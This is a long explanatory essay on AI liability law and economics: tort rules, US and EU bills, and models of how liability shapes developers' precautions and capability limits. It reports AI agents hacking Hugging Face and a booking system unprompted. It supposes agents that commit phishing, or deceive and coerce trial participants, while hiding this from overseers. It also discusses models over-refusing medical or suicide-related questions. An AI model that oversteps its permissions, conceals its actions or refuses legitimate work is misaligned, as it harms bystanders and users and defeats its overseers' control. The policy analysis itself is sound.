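# Whether liability for operators and users is enough to make them limit what AI systems can do

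## The claim, and the law it relies on

Liability is a legal duty to pay for harm or to suffer some other sanction for it. An injured person can often sue whoever caused the injury, under rules known in the United States and other common-law countries as tort law. Payment compensates the victim and also deters harm, because people who expect to pay for the damage they do have a reason to do less of it. A growing number of politicians, lawyers and researchers want to apply this deterrent to artificial intelligence. They argue that the people who build, deploy and use AI systems will limit what the systems can do if they must pay for the harm the systems cause.

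The argument became central to American AI politics in the autumn of 2026. In July, OpenAI had been testing the hacking skills of AI agents, which are systems that carry out tasks by themselves with tools such as a web browser. During the test, hundreds of agents broke into Hugging Face, a platform where developers share AI models, though nobody at OpenAI had told them to. Liu (2026), in *Senate Hearing Weighs Threats From Unrestrained AI Agents After OpenAI Hack*, reports testimony that OpenAI launched about 10,000 agents in the test and that roughly 700 took part in the break-in. Stanciuc (2026), in *Trump’s AI liability push leaves rogue-agent blame unclear*, quotes Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent telling Congress in September that the best guarantee of safety is that "the creators are liable for what they build and generate".

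### From a lawsuit to a limit

In *The Case for AI Liability* (2025), Gabriel Weil, a law professor at the University of Houston, develops the argument much more fully. He starts from the fact that experts disagree widely about how dangerous AI is. A legislature has to settle that disagreement before it writes safety rules, and may settle it badly, whereas a court can wait for an injury and make whoever caused it pay. Companies also know their own systems better than regulators do. A fixed rule gives them reason to do only what it requires, but a company that pays for all the harm it causes has reason to keep adding precautions as long as each costs less than the harm it prevents. Weil thinks this matters most for bystanders, who have no contract with the company and cannot punish it by taking their business elsewhere.

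Removing or fencing off a dangerous capability is one such precaution. In its strongest form, then, the claim is that a company will draw a capability boundary (block a function, withhold a permission, restrict who may use the system, or decline to release it) whenever the harm it would otherwise pay for exceeds what the capability earns. No official has to know where the boundary should lie. For that to happen, five things must all hold:

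1. Someone can trace the harm to a particular person or company.
2. The victim, or a public authority, brings a claim.
3. The payment that the defendant can expect is large.
4. The person who makes the decisions responds to that prospect.
5. The response is a capability boundary, and not a warning, a disclaimer, an insurance policy or an exit from the business.

A company's expected liability depends on the chances that investigators trace an accident to it, that the victims sue and that they win, multiplied together. Suppose a certain kind of accident costs its victims $1 million. If investigators trace half of these accidents to the company, a fifth of those victims sue and half of the suits succeed, the company expects to pay $50,000 per accident. It will keep any capability that earns more than that per accident.

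Axios' *Making companies liable could rein in runaway AI* describes a small case from Australia. A man who wanted to join a full fitness class left the booking to his AI agent, which allegedly broke into the booking software and gave him another customer's place. Liability quickly runs into problems here. The other customer might never learn why the place disappeared, and even if they did, a missed class is hardly worth suing over. A company that did have to pay could add a sentence to its terms of service and leave the agent unchanged.

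Bigger harms attract more investigators and lawyers, though tracing them remains difficult. At the Senate hearing that Liu covered, Senator Andy Kim worried that many incidents with AI agents never become public. A model's opacity may be less of an obstacle than it looks. Anat Lior, a law professor at Drexel University, told Axios that if an autonomous car runs a red light, a court may infer fault from that alone, without access to the underlying data. The Future of Life Institute's *Holding AI Companies Accountable for Catastrophic Harm* (2026) warns of failures too large for any victim, deployer or insurer to absorb. A company facing damages beyond its total assets is judgment-proof. It loses the same amount whether the harm is twice its worth or a hundred times its worth, so damages beyond its assets add no deterrence.

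Liability also has to deter the managers who decide what to release, even though the company pays the damages. *How Should AI Liability Work? (Part II)*, an essay in the AI policy newsletter Hyperdimensional, argues that managers tend to put extreme risks out of mind because the costs are too big to plan for. Senator Chris Murphy argues that executives whose products do damage should face punishment, possibly prison, according to *美國參議員推AI Agent責任法案 防範惡意自動化攻擊*, a report from Taiwan by 葉 (2026).

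Supporters say least about whether companies will respond to liability by limiting what their systems can do. Weil, one of those supporters, suggests that companies under pressure might change a system's architecture, test it harder before release, and do more research on alignment (getting a model to pursue the goals its makers intend) and interpretability (working out what goes on inside it). Some of these steps could lead to a narrower system, but much of this work would make the system safer without reducing its capabilities, which may still be a good result. Companies also have cheaper options than limiting a system or making it safer. They can issue a warning and leave the user to take care, or use a disclaimer or an insurance policy to move the loss to someone else. They can also quit the business, though their customers may then go to a rival with less to lose.

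### Negligence, strict liability and product liability

The legal rule a court applies determines which behavior liability affects and how strongly. Under negligence, people pay damages only if they failed to take reasonable care. Weil gives the example of a driver who runs over a pedestrian. The court will ask whether the driver was drunk, texting or speeding, but not whether the trip was worth the risk to other people or whether a lighter car would have done. Weil expects courts to be similarly narrow with AI, checking whether a company followed established safety practices but not whether it should have built a system with those abilities at all. If he is right, negligence liability will affect how carefully companies act but hardly affect their decisions about whether to do something at all, and limiting what an AI system can do is usually a decision of that kind.

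Under strict liability, whoever causes a harm pays for it, however careful they were. A contractor who blasts rock with dynamite pays for the neighbour's cracked wall even if the crew did everything properly. Because care is no defence, the contractor has to consider whether to dig instead. Strict liability is therefore the natural rule for anyone who hopes lawsuits will limit what AI can do. But Ryan Calo, a law professor at the University of Washington, told Axios that under current law American courts are unlikely to impose it on AI makers, at least if judges regard AI as socially useful. Plaintiffs would then have to prove carelessness in testing, release, monitoring or safeguards while norms of reasonable practice are still forming. Calo does think negligence liability can push companies towards stronger testing and controls, as it has in computer security.

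Product liability covers makers and sellers of defective goods. If a wheel snaps off a toy car and a child chokes on it, the parents can sue the manufacturer. The defect may be faulty assembly of that one car, a design that makes every car's wheels come loose, or a missing warning about small parts. People often describe product liability as strict, and it is for faulty assembly, but it has become less so for designs. Hyperdimensional explains that an influential 1998 restatement of the law (a guide for judges, without the force of statute) told courts to weigh a design's risks against its usefulness, which brings the test close to negligence. Almost everything an AI model does is a matter of design. Still, a design claim can target a specific feature. Parents of boys who died in a car crash sued the company behind Snapchat over a "speed filter" that displayed how fast a phone was moving,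 arguing that it encouraged reckless driving. A court that accepts such a theory is in effect saying that the product should not have included the feature.

### What each party can restrict

Three parties could end up paying, and each controls different things. The developer, the company that trains and releases a model, has the most options. It can train the model to refuse certain tasks, filter its output, reserve a risky version for vetted customers, or not release the model at all. The operator, or deployer, uses the system in its own service or business. Operators usually cannot alter the model, but they decide which accounts, files and tools it can use, how much money it can spend, and which actions need a human's approval. The user gives the instructions or relies on the output, and can restrict little beyond the task and the passwords provided for it.

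In the Australian case, the developer could have trained the agent to leave security flaws alone. The business offering the agent could have limited it to the buttons an ordinary customer sees. The user could have asked it to book his fitness class only if a place came free, though only if it had occurred to him that the agent might do anything else.

Weil describes a harder case. A user tells an agent to start a profitable internet business, and the agent decides that the easiest way is to send phishing emails and steal identities, then conceals what it did. The user could not prevent or discover this by taking reasonable care. Holding the user liable would compensate the victims if the user had any money, but the only limit the user could set in response would be to stop using agents. Weil helped design a Rhode Island bill, SB 358, for this situation. Under the bill, the developer would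 pay if victims proved that the agent's conduct would be a tort if a human had done it, and that neither the user nor any intermediary that modified the system intended the conduct or could reasonably have foreseen it.

The division of control is sometimes less clear. Anyone can download an open-weight model, run it on their own hardware and remove the developer's safety limits. An operator who does this holds most of the developer's powers. Data providers are often involved too, alongside developers, deployers and users, and UIC Law Library's *AI as a Product* warns that liability is hard to divide among all these parties.

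### Who relies on the claim, and who doubts it

*Trump's AI Liability Push Opens Blame Game for Models Gone Rogue* (Eastland, 2026) reports that Bessent and David Sacks, the former White House AI czar, believe existing liability law will do more for safety than new rules would. Bessent has accused the AI companies of asking the government for a shield against lawsuits, and refuses to provide one. "They can slow down any time they want to," he said in an interview quoted in *If AI is going to destroy humanity* (Pringle, 2026). Sacks is much less alarmed, and told CBS News that fear of AI was turning into a panic (*It's up to AI developers to ensure their tech is safe*).

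The senators behind the autumn's bills believe in deterrence, as Bessent does, but doubt that current law provides it. Law360's *Senate Panel Seeks To Hold AI Giants Liable For Rogue Hacks* describes a bipartisan push for civil and criminal liability for both makers and users of advanced models, to give companies more incentive to stop rogue attacks. Josh Hawley, the Missouri Republican who chaired the hearing, said "if you break it, you pay for it". Most Republicans on his subcommittee were less enthusiastic. Rick Scott and Joni Ernst stressed competition with China, according to Roll Call's *Senators debate liability for ‘rogue’ AI agents* (2026).

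The Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit that campaigns on AI risk, published two model bills in July 2026. The catastrophe bill would make developers strictly liable if a frontier model kills 100 people, seriously injures 500, significantly disrupts critical infrastructure or destroys $1 billion of property, in one event or over twelve months. It covers general-purpose models trained with more than 10²⁶ computing operations, and it exempts operators and users entirely. It would therefore increase the pressure on developers, who have the most control over the model, but not on the businesses that decide what the model may access. The companion bill, summarised in Future of Life Institute (2026), treats the frontier developer as a manufacturer but lets courts hold developers, distributors and deployers liable together, with each one's share based on its contribution to the harm. Both bills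 would void contracts that shift a developer's liability to its customers.

Critics who fear for innovation expect liability to change companies' behaviour too much. Reason's *Josh Hawley and Democrat Allies Target AI* (2025) argued that Hawley's bills would set back American AI and the economy. Hyperdimensional observes that vaccines, rocket launches and social media all developed with some protection from lawsuits, and warns that tort claims could end the software industry's dynamism. Weil replies that if AI is as valuable as its champions believe, companies will still have good reason to build it after paying for its harms. But Hyperdimensional also holds that liability alone gives only a weak incentive against catastrophic risks. This is compatible with its warning about tort claims, because a company can take the threat of routine lawsuits seriously while giving little thought to a once-a-century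 disaster.

Others want both liability and regulation. The research institute LawAI recommends that Congress make the parties jointly liable and create duties to test for unexpected abilities, monitor systems in use and report harms. *The Stick the Carrot and the Net* (2025), from the advocacy group Americans for Responsible Innovation, describes deterrence, market-driven governance and quick relief for victims as separate philosophies and argues for blending them. Reuters' *US Senators Mull Pact Requiring AI Giants to Prevent Catastrophic Risks* (2026) reported that in September 2026 senators were discussing something similar, a duty of care under which the commerce secretary could demand proof that developers were taking reasonable steps. The secretary could use that power before anyone was harmed.

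### The law in December 2026

The European Union will soon have the clearest rule. Its revised Product Liability Directive applies to products that reach the market after 9 December 2026. It treats software, including AI systems, as a product and makes manufacturers liable for defects without proof of fault. Courts can order a company to disclose evidence, and can presume a defect or a causal link when technical complexity makes proof excessively difficult. But only individuals can claim for losses such as injury, damaged property or destroyed data, so a company in Hugging Face's position would need another legal basis to sue.

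In 2022 the European Commission proposed a separate AI Liability Directive, which would have made fault-based claims easier, but it withdrew the proposal in 2025. Jahangir (2026), in *Is Europe Ready for Advanced AI?*, reports that several members of the European Parliament point to the gap this left, while Henna Virkkunen, the Commission's technology chief, maintains that the EU's AI Act already deals with the risks from autonomous agents. The Act works through obligations and fines.

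Since January 2026, California's AB 316 has barred anyone who developed, modified or used an AI system from defending a lawsuit by arguing that the AI caused the harm autonomously. The law applies to individual users as well as companies. It does not create strict liability. According to the legal website Humanoid Liability, defendants can still argue that they took ordinary care, that the harm was unforeseeable, that the AI did not cause it, or that the plaintiff was partly at fault.

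American federal law offers less support. The main hacking statute, the Computer Fraud and Abuse Act, requires prosecutors to prove that the defendant knew the access was unauthorised. *The legal questions raised by agentic AI hacks* (Johnson, 2026) reports that Leonard Bailey, a former head of the Justice Department's computer-crime cybersecurity unit, would not bring such a charge over an agent's hack under the present text. The attorney Elimu Kajunju disagreed, arguing that only the first company to suffer such an incident can plausibly say it did not know, because after the third or fourth, everyone knows. The Georgetown law professor Paul Ohm told senators that state tort law and the federal ban on unfair and deceptive practices could already be used in civil suits, though he urged strict liability where agents cause death, physical injury or damage to critical infrastructure. Weil told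 Bloomberg that agents could do things that would be crimes if a human did them, and leave nobody liable.

Several pending proposals would fill the gap in different ways. The AI LEAD Act, which Hawley and the Democrat Dick Durbin introduced in September 2025, would classify AI systems as products. Drug & Device Law (2025) lists four grounds for liability under it: negligent design, negligent failure to warn, breach of an express warranty, and strict liability for an unreasonably dangerous defect. Operators could face claims for misusing or modifying a system, but could seek dismissal if the developer is available and solvent (Barnes & Thornburg, *New Federal Legislation Proposes Product Liability Standards for AI Systems*, 2025). Senator Marsha Blackburn's discussion draft of March 2026 would require both developers and operators to prevent foreseeable harm (Barnes & Thornburg, *Proposed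 Senate Bill Could Bring Sweeping Changes to AI Liability*, 2026). Representative Lori Trahan's draft CLAIM Act would be the strictest on developers. Wu (2026), in *Democrat rolls out AI liability proposal*, says it would make suits by third parties easier, and in Stanciuc's account developers would be liable even if they had taken reasonable care.

Hawley and Murphy's AI Agent Accountability Act is the bill that comes closest to regulating capability itself. It would amend the hacking statute to make operators criminally and civilly liable if they knew that their agent would recklessly cause hacking damage. Developers would face the same liability if they knew or should have known that their agent could hack and failed to put reasonable safeguards in place. Stanciuc describes these safeguards as reasonable limits on a model's hacking skills. 葉, in a fuller account, describes them as reasonable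 protective measures against hacking, which a developer might be able to provide by monitoring its agents more closely without reducing their skills.

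## What economic theory predicts for a single company

Economists describe the effect of liability with a simple model. A company spends an amount x on precautions, and the probability of an accident, p(x), falls as x rises. An accident costs its victims L. The total cost to society is the cost of precautions plus the expected harm, x + p(x)L, and the efficient amount of precaution minimizes this total. At that amount, the company takes every precaution that costs less than the expected harm it prevents and none that costs more. In the basic version, only the company can affect the risk.

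Suppose a company runs an AI agent that might wipe a stranger's business records, which would cost the stranger $1 million. Without precautions, the chance of this is 10% a year. Monitoring that costs $20,000 a year reduces the chance to 4%, and a $60,000 version reduces it to 2%. The total expected cost to society is $100,000 a year with no monitoring, $60,000 with the cheaper version and $80,000 with the more expensive one. The cheaper monitoring is the efficient choice, although some accidents will still happen.

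Strict liability leads the company to that choice without the court having to decide what counts as reasonable care. The company pays $1 million for every accident, so its costs equal society's, and it picks the option with the lowest total cost. Under negligence, the court must make that decision. If it correctly settles on the $20,000 monitoring, a company that buys it owes nothing for accidents and pays only $20,000 a year. A company that buys nothing can expect to pay $100,000 a year in damages. So the company buys the cheaper monitoring and has no reason to go further.

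Negligence works as well as strict liability if the court sets the right standard. Weil (2024), in *Tort Law Should Be the Centerpiece of AI Governance*, doubts that courts can do this for AI, because a standard based on established practices gives a company no reason to look for new precautions. He was responding to *Tort Law and Frontier AI Governance* by van der Merwe, Ramakrishnan and Anderljung (2024), who are a little more hopeful about negligence. Courts usually treat a company that falls behind its industry's safety customs as careless, even if no regulation requires those customs. That gives companies that lag a reason to catch up, though some company has to start the custom.

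### How much, as well as how carefully

Even with the cheaper monitoring, the agent causes an expected $40,000 of harm a year, which the company pays for under strict liability and the victims bear under negligence. If the agent earns $45,000 a year before safety costs, the company makes $25,000 under negligence and keeps the agent running. Under strict liability it loses $15,000 a year and shuts the agent down, which is the right result if $45,000 is the agent's full value to everyone.

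Economists distinguish a company's care level, which is how carefully it does something, from its activity level, which is how much of it the company does. Ketan Ramakrishnan illustrates the difference in *Tort Law at the Frontier of Artificial Intelligence* (2026) with a truck driver who takes a long route to the grocery store because the scenery is slightly better. Few judges would let a jury hold him liable for that choice. If he had to pay for every pedestrian he hit, he would take the long route only when the view was worth more to him than the added danger to others.

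All of this assumes that every accident leads to payment. If only a share q of them does, the company expects to pay q × L for each accident, and it takes too little care under either rule. For example, if only one accident in twenty leads to payment, the company that runs the record-wiping agent would expect to pay $5,000 a year under strict liability with no monitoring. The $20,000 monitoring would save it only $3,000, so it would buy none.

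In theory, the remedy is to raise the damages to L/q. If one accident in twenty leads to payment, the court would award $20 million for a $1 million loss, making the company's expected payment per accident $1 million again. In AXRP's *Suing Labs for AI Risk with Gabriel Weil*, a 2024 podcast interview, Weil attributes this argument to the economists Mitchell Polinsky and Steven Shavell and admits that American courts have not followed it. Those courts reserve punitive damages, which exceed the victim's loss, for malice or recklessness, and have been wary of awards that are a large multiple of that loss. Many lawyers see punitive damages as a way to express disapproval, and a company that was merely hard to catch may not have done anything especially bad.

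### Where a capability boundary fits

A developer can limit an AI system by taking more care, for example by blocking one kind of request and otherwise selling the model as before, or by reducing its activity, which includes not releasing the model at all. A driver can likewise slow down near a school or stay at home. If negligence suits do not cover activity levels, the threat of them should lead developers to add many filters but rarely to withhold a product.

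Weil thinks that is roughly what would happen, and he gives a further reason in a July 2026 manuscript that Ramakrishnan quotes. Some dangerous behaviour may emerge in ways that present science can neither predict nor prevent, and a court then cannot name a reasonable precaution that the developer failed to take. Weil would have courts treat the riskiest AI development as an abnormally dangerous activity. In *Your AI Breaks It?*, he points out that under this category the owner of a pet tiger is liable if it injures a neighbour's hand, however good the cage was.

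Ramakrishnan disagrees about both the concept and the law. Releasing a model despite a substantial risk that it will misbehave can be described as releasing too much, but it can equally be described as releasing carelessly, which he finds more natural. Courts have also treated whole activities as negligent. In 2014 the Pennsylvania Supreme Court held that a drug company breaches its duty of care if it markets a drug that it knows, or should know, is too harmful for anyone to use. In a 1951 English case about a woman hit by a cricket ball, Lord Reid wrote that if a ground was too dangerous for cricket, nobody should play there.

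He adds that judges excuse the scenic drive because society accepts driving, and that society has not accepted the release of dangerous AI in the same way. Jurors hear broad instructions about what a reasonably careful person would do, which don't mention care levels or activity levels. A developer that told them it could do nothing to reduce the risk, and released the model anyway, would risk punitive damages. Ramakrishnan found no case in which an AI developer had tried this defence. The developers all said they had taken reasonable precautions.

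That last piece of evidence shows what defence lawyers think will persuade a jury, but not yet what courts will hold. The precedents establish that a court can call a release negligent, but the Pennsylvania rule concerns a drug that nobody should take, and few AI models have no legitimate use. An agent that can break into a network can also find security flaws for the network's owner to repair, so a jury would have to decide whether the benefits justified the danger. Ramakrishnan himself notes that judges sometimes keep such questions from juries. Car dealers, for example, have no duty to check whether their customers hold a driving licence.

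The theory predicts that negligence will spread capability boundaries more readily than it creates them, because a plaintiff has a stronger case once another company has set one. In 2026 Anthropic released a model with powerful hacking skills first to selected organisations, including some responsible for critical infrastructure, and OpenAI asked users to verify their identity before doing high-risk security work. If such practices become customary, a plaintiff suing a less careful developer can point to a specific precaution that it omitted. Weil accepted in the AXRP interview that negligence could work in a case of this kind.

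Strict liability avoids the question of reasonable care, but if it applies only to abnormally dangerous capabilities, someone has to decide which capabilities qualify. Ramakrishnan compares a model that can attack critical infrastructure by itself with one that finds vulnerabilities in sophisticated code and one that finds them in simple code. He sees no natural place to draw the line without judging how much harm each is likely to do and what would justify releasing it, and a negligence case requires the same judgments. Whether an activity counts as abnormally dangerous also depends partly on how unusual it is, so the category would fit less well as more developers acquired the same capabilities.

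### Benefits that the developer does not collect

Strict liability can also lead a developer to limit its model too much, because the developer pays for all the harm the model does but collects only part of the benefit. Suppose that answering questions about safe and unsafe doses of a common medicine earns a developer $2 million, is worth another $8 million to patients and doctors, and leads to $5 million of harm through overdoses. Society is $5 million better off if the model answers, but the developer loses $3 million, so it is better off if the model refuses.

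Ramakrishnan uses the dosage example, without these figures, to argue for negligence, under which the developer would pay only if its decision to answer was unjustified. He worries about many small decisions like this. A model might decline to discuss suicide with a lawyer researching AI liability, or to write code that is almost always harmless. Because some consumers have mental health problems, a developer might also abandon consumer chatbots and sell to businesses instead.

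Weil proposes that the government reward the benefits separately, through grants, tax credits or prizes. Shavell makes the same argument about risky activities in general. Ramakrishnan replies that a general subsidy would not change the decision about any particular capability. If the government gave the developer in the example $8 million for its work on AI, the developer would keep the money whether or not its model discussed medicines, and would still save $3 million by making the model refuse. The subsidy would have to pay for those answers specifically, and no agency could administer such detailed payments across everything a general-purpose model does.

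He seems to be right about that, but his argument applies only where refusing is the developer's cheapest way to avoid the harm. Weil expects developers will often be able to make a system much safer without giving up many of its benefits. If a $1 million safeguard could spot most of the people at risk of overdose and reduce the harm to $500,000, the developer would earn $500,000 by installing it and answering everyone else. A company under strict liability will choose a capability boundary when the revenue it gives up is less than the cost of making the capability safe plus the damages it would still have to pay. That calculation includes neither public benefits nor any general preference for less capable systems.

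Negligence liability could also produce excessive limits, because courts make mistakes and even a successful defence is expensive. Ramakrishnan thinks judges can contain the problem by dismissing weak claims early. How well this works depends on the judges, and a developer deciding what its model should refuse has to guess what they will do.

### A company with too little to lose

Both rules assume that the company can pay for the harm it causes, but some companies cannot. Economists call this the judgment-proof problem, after the title of a 1986 article by Shavell. It also arose with small oil drillers in Texas that could not have paid for a serious spill. Van der Merwe and colleagues add that judges sometimes limit liability for enormous losses anyway.

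Ramakrishnan gives the example of an AI developer with $5 billion in assets whose model could cause a $200 billion catastrophe. The risk is 2% if the developer takes no precautions. It can choose a basic safety regime for $10 million, an advanced one for $50 million or a comprehensive one for $200 million. Because the developer can lose no more than its $5 billion in a catastrophe, its expected cost under strict liability is the price of the regime plus the remaining risk multiplied by $5 billion. The expected cost to society includes the remaining risk multiplied by the full $200 billion.

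| Total spending on safety | Risk of catastrophe | Developer's expected cost under strict liability | Society's expected cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 2% | $100 million | $4 billion |
| $10 million | 1% | $60 million | $2.01 billion |
| $50 million | 0.5% | $75 million | $1.05 billion |
| $200 million | 0.1% | $205 million | $400 million |

The developer stops at $10 million because moving to the $50 million regime would cost it another $40 million and reduce its expected loss by only $25 million. That move would spare society $1 billion of expected harm. The $200 million regime has the lowest cost to society but is the developer's worst choice. Strict liability gives this developer too little incentive to spend more than $10 million, although the Future of Life Institute (2026) argues that it gives developers a powerful incentive to make their models safe before release.

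A negligence rule can do better than strict liability. Suppose the court treats the $50 million regime as reasonable care. A developer that adopts it pays $50 million and owes nothing even if the catastrophe happens. If the developer falls short of that standard, its cheapest option is the basic regime, at an expected cost of $60 million. It will therefore comply, which halves the risk compared with strict liability. Negligence has this advantage because a company that damages would bankrupt saves a great deal by avoiding them altogether, while slightly lower damages would still take everything it has.

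This advantage does not extend to the best regime, which costs $200 million. Ramakrishnan writes that negligence would also give the developer a significant incentive to adopt that regime, but his own figures imply that it would not. Even with no precautions, the developer's expected liability is $100 million, so avoiding liability cannot save it more than that. If the court set the standard at $200 million, the developer would ignore it, spend $10 million on the basic regime and accept a 1% chance of bankruptcy. No liability rule that only makes the company pay after a catastrophe can change this, because the company does not have enough to lose.

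A richer company would behave differently, even with assets well below $200 billion. With assets above $30 billion, it would meet a $200 million negligence standard. Above $37.5 billion, it would also choose the comprehensive regime under strict liability, even though a company with $37.5 billion could pay for less than a fifth of the harm. How much insolvency weakens deterrence therefore depends on the cost of the precaution as well as the size of the disaster. Even a small developer might find a cheap capability boundary worthwhile, but withholding its best model could cost more than the company is worth.

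A company may also have no reason to consider how large a disaster would be. In another of Ramakrishnan's examples, a developer worth less than $1 trillion can release a model in one of two ways. Each carries a 1% risk of an accident, which would do $1 trillion of damage in one case and $5 trillion in the other, and the more dangerous release earns more. Under strict liability the developer has no reason to prefer the safer release, since either accident would bankrupt it. Under negligence it does have a reason, provided that the extra care improves its chance of persuading a jury that it behaved reasonably. Ramakrishnan thinks this would also help inside the company, because the general counsel could tell managers that good safety practices offer some protection from ruin.

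Liability may even encourage recklessness after a first disaster. A company that has caused more harm than it can pay for may wait years for the judgment. During that time, another accident would cost it little because it already expects to lose everything, while a risky new model might earn enough to save it. Finance scholars call this gambling for resurrection. Ramakrishnan fears that an AI developer in this position would try to build more powerful systems even faster.

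### Paying for disasters that did not happen

Weil accepts that no court can collect damages for a catastrophe that bankrupts the defendant or destroys the legal system. The L/q formula doesn't help because q is close to zero, so the award would have to be close to infinite. He proposes that courts collect damages earlier, when an AI system causes a smaller harm in a way that suggests it could have caused a far larger one.

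In his example, a company puts an AI system in charge of a clinical trial for a risky new drug. The system has trouble finding volunteers, so it deceives and coerces people into taking part and hides this from its overseers. A hundred participants fall ill and lose $100,000 each, so ordinary damages come to $10 million. The jury also concludes that deploying a system like this carried a 0.2% chance of a catastrophe costing $1 trillion. The expected cost of that risk was $2 billion, so each plaintiff receives $20 million in punitive damages on top of the $100,000.

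This could solve the problem of the developer with $5 billion. A 2% risk of a $200 billion catastrophe has an expected cost of $4 billion, which the developer can pay. If a smaller accident were certain to expose the risk and lead to a lawsuit, the developer would face costs very close to those in society's column of the table and would choose the $200 million regime.

The deterrent effect of punitive awards depends heavily on how likely a revealing accident is. If only one reckless deployment in ten leads to such an accident, each award has to be ten times as large for the expected payment to match the expected harm, and the developer may again be unable to pay. If the chance is one in a hundred, the punitive award could add at most $50 million to this developer's expected costs, because it has only $5 billion to take. Adding the $100 million it stands to lose through the catastrophe itself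 brings the total to at most $150 million, which is still less than the $200 million that the regime costs.

Weil acknowledges that his scheme works badly if companies think such warning accidents are unlikely. Daniel Filan, who interviewed him for AXRP, suggested that they might be unlikely because a very capable system may either behave well or do something terrible without anyone catching it, with few clumsy failures in between. Weil answered that some systems would still misbehave in ways people could detect, for instance because their only goal was to finish one task, regardless of what happened afterwards. But no one knows how common such cases will be.

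Another danger is that companies will remove the warnings without reducing the risk. In the clinical trial example, the developer could prevent another lawsuit by barring the system from contacting volunteers. That would be a capability boundary, and perhaps a sensible one, but the system would be as willing to deceive people as before. A company might fix dozens of small problems this way and have fewer accidents each year without lowering the chance of a catastrophe. In the AXRP interview, Weil called this a Goodhart problem, after the observation that a measure stops being reliable once people make it a target.

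Weil would raise punitive damages the more that the steps a company would take to avoid the small harm also make the large one less likely. This would target the right accidents, but a jury would have to estimate both the chance of a catastrophe that never happened and how much precautions the company never took would have reduced it. The economist Robin Hanson has suggested a fixed formula instead, in which damages rise with the number of danger signs in a case, counted from a checklist. Weil considers that arbitrary. He would let experts from both sides argue before the jury, and thinks that errors in individual cases matter little as long as juries do not consistently err in the same direction.

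Existing law is also an obstacle to Weil's proposal. Besides the requirement of malice or recklessness, there is no precedent for calculating damages from harm that did not occur. Weil told AXRP that he did not expect courts to make the change on their own, and he looks to legislatures to do it. He would also require developers to carry more insurance as their models become more capable, partly because a developer that does not believe in the risk will not be deterred by liability.

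Oxford Law Blogs (2025) describes another way to put more money at stake, in which AI companies pay part of the cost of each other's catastrophic failures. Each company would then have a reason to share safety tools with its rivals. A careless company would still lose no more than its own assets, so any improvement in its behaviour would depend on help or pressure from the others.

### Reasons not to look for danger

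In the accident model, the company knows how likely an accident is. An AI developer often doesn't, and has to find out by testing. Ramakrishnan argues that liability discourages this testing. Test results may help a plaintiff prove that the model caused an injury. They may also show that the developer knew about the danger, which makes punitive damages more likely. A company may therefore prefer not to run a test, follow up on a worrying result, or tell anyone about it.

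A company's expected liability is p × q × L, where p is the chance of an accident, q is the share of accidents that lead to payment, and L is the loss. This gives the company a reason to make accidents rarer, as supporters of liability hope, but also a reason to make them harder to trace, which lowers q without helping victims.

Ramakrishnan gives the example of a developer deciding whether to publish a model's weights, the numbers needed to run a copy of it. Publishing them makes the model easier for criminals to misuse. It also makes attacks harder to trace. If the developer keeps the model on its own servers, its logs may show who used it for an attack, but the victims of an attack with a downloaded copy may never find out which model the attacker used. Suppose an attack would do $1 billion of damage. If the model stays on the developer's servers, the risk of an attack is 1% and investigators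 can trace half of the attacks. If the weights are open, the risk is 2% and investigators can trace only one attack in twenty. Publishing the weights therefore raises the expected harm from $10 million to $20 million but lowers the developer's expected liability from $5 million to $1 million.

Liability here rewards the developer for giving up control of its model, after which it can no longer limit what the model can do. In theory, damages of L/q, the harm divided by the probability that an attack is traced, would correct this incentive. They would be $2 billion for an attack through the developer's servers and $20 billion for one with open weights. But a court would have to know what share of attacks go untraced under each kind of release, and the developer would have to be able to pay.

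Ramakrishnan thinks switching to strict liability would only slightly reduce developers' incentive to avoid creating evidence of carelessness. Plaintiffs would no longer need that evidence to win, but proof of bad behaviour would still increase punitive damages and awards for pain and suffering. Evidence about what caused the harm would become even more dangerous to the company, because under strict liability causation alone is enough to make it pay. Negligence at least gives the developer a reason to hesitate before an open release, since a jury may decide that it chose the riskier method without good cause, but the case reaches a jury only if the victims can identify the model.

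Testing can also protect a company, because a developer that has looked hard for problems and fixed them can present this as proof of reasonable care. OpenAI did so in its defence against the parents of Adam Raine, a teenager who killed himself after long conversations with ChatGPT. The protection is greatest when the tests find nothing, or something that is cheap to fix. A test that reveals a serious danger in a profitable model, the kind of danger the public most needs to know about, puts the developer in a much worse position.

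Courts can reduce the benefit a company gets from ignorance. Some already relax the rules of proof when the defendant has clearly been careless. In the American case *Zuchowicz v. United States*, Judge Guido Calabresi wrote that if an act is negligent because it makes a certain kind of accident more likely, and that kind of accident happens, a jury may conclude that the act caused it. Ramakrishnan would add a rule for obvious malfunctions. If a chatbot urged a user to commit suicide, a jury could find the developer negligent based on that behaviour, without any internal company documents.

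Lawsuits also make some information public. The Raine family's complaint alleged that OpenAI had cut months of planned safety evaluation to one week, and several later complaints repeated the allegation. Ramakrishnan cites research suggesting that damage to a company's reputation can deter it more than the money it has to pay. However, that research concerns other industries. Fear of bad publicity also gives a company one more reason not to write things down.

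Legislatures could go further and penalise ignorance directly. Ramakrishnan suggests extra damages for developers that fail to discover and disclose the harm they cause, or that do not hire independent investigators. After a catastrophe, directors and officers could be personally liable if the company had not hired such investigators, or had omitted a comparable developer's precaution that might have prevented the disaster. Liability for omitting a precaution would give a company a strong reason to copy a rival's limits on what its AI system can do.

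Ramakrishnan doubts that these measures would be enough. Makers of chemicals and cars are also tempted to avoid bad news, but regulators can require them to run tests. California and New York now require frontier AI developers to publish safety protocols and report serious incidents. This is a weaker check because the developers still do most of the investigating. In 2024 Ramakrishnan argued in the Wall Street Journal that tort law was the best way to regulate AI and that detailed regulation might be premature. By 2026 he had concluded that independent experts or officials must have the power to check developers' work before anyone is hurt, because the dangerous capabilities had begun to appear.

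## What theory predicts when developer and operator share control

In the accident model, one company controls the whole risk, but with AI at least two parties usually share control. A developer may test a diagnostic system badly, and a hospital may then let its doctors rely on the system without checking its results. Making one of them liable also changes the other's behaviour, because liability affects the system's price and how much care each expects the other to take.

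Bruce Hay and Kathryn Spier analyzed the basic case for ordinary products in 2005. A customer uses a product that may injure bystanders, and the risk depends on both the manufacturer's design and the customer's care. Hay and Spier found that making only the customer liable is enough to give both parties the right incentives, provided that the customer can pay for the harm and can see how safe the product is. Suppose a machine causes an expected $300 of harm a year and a safer version causes $100. A liable customer will pay up to $200 a year more for the safer machine, so the manufacturer will build it if the extra cost is less than that. Liability also gives the customer a strong reason to use the machine carefully.

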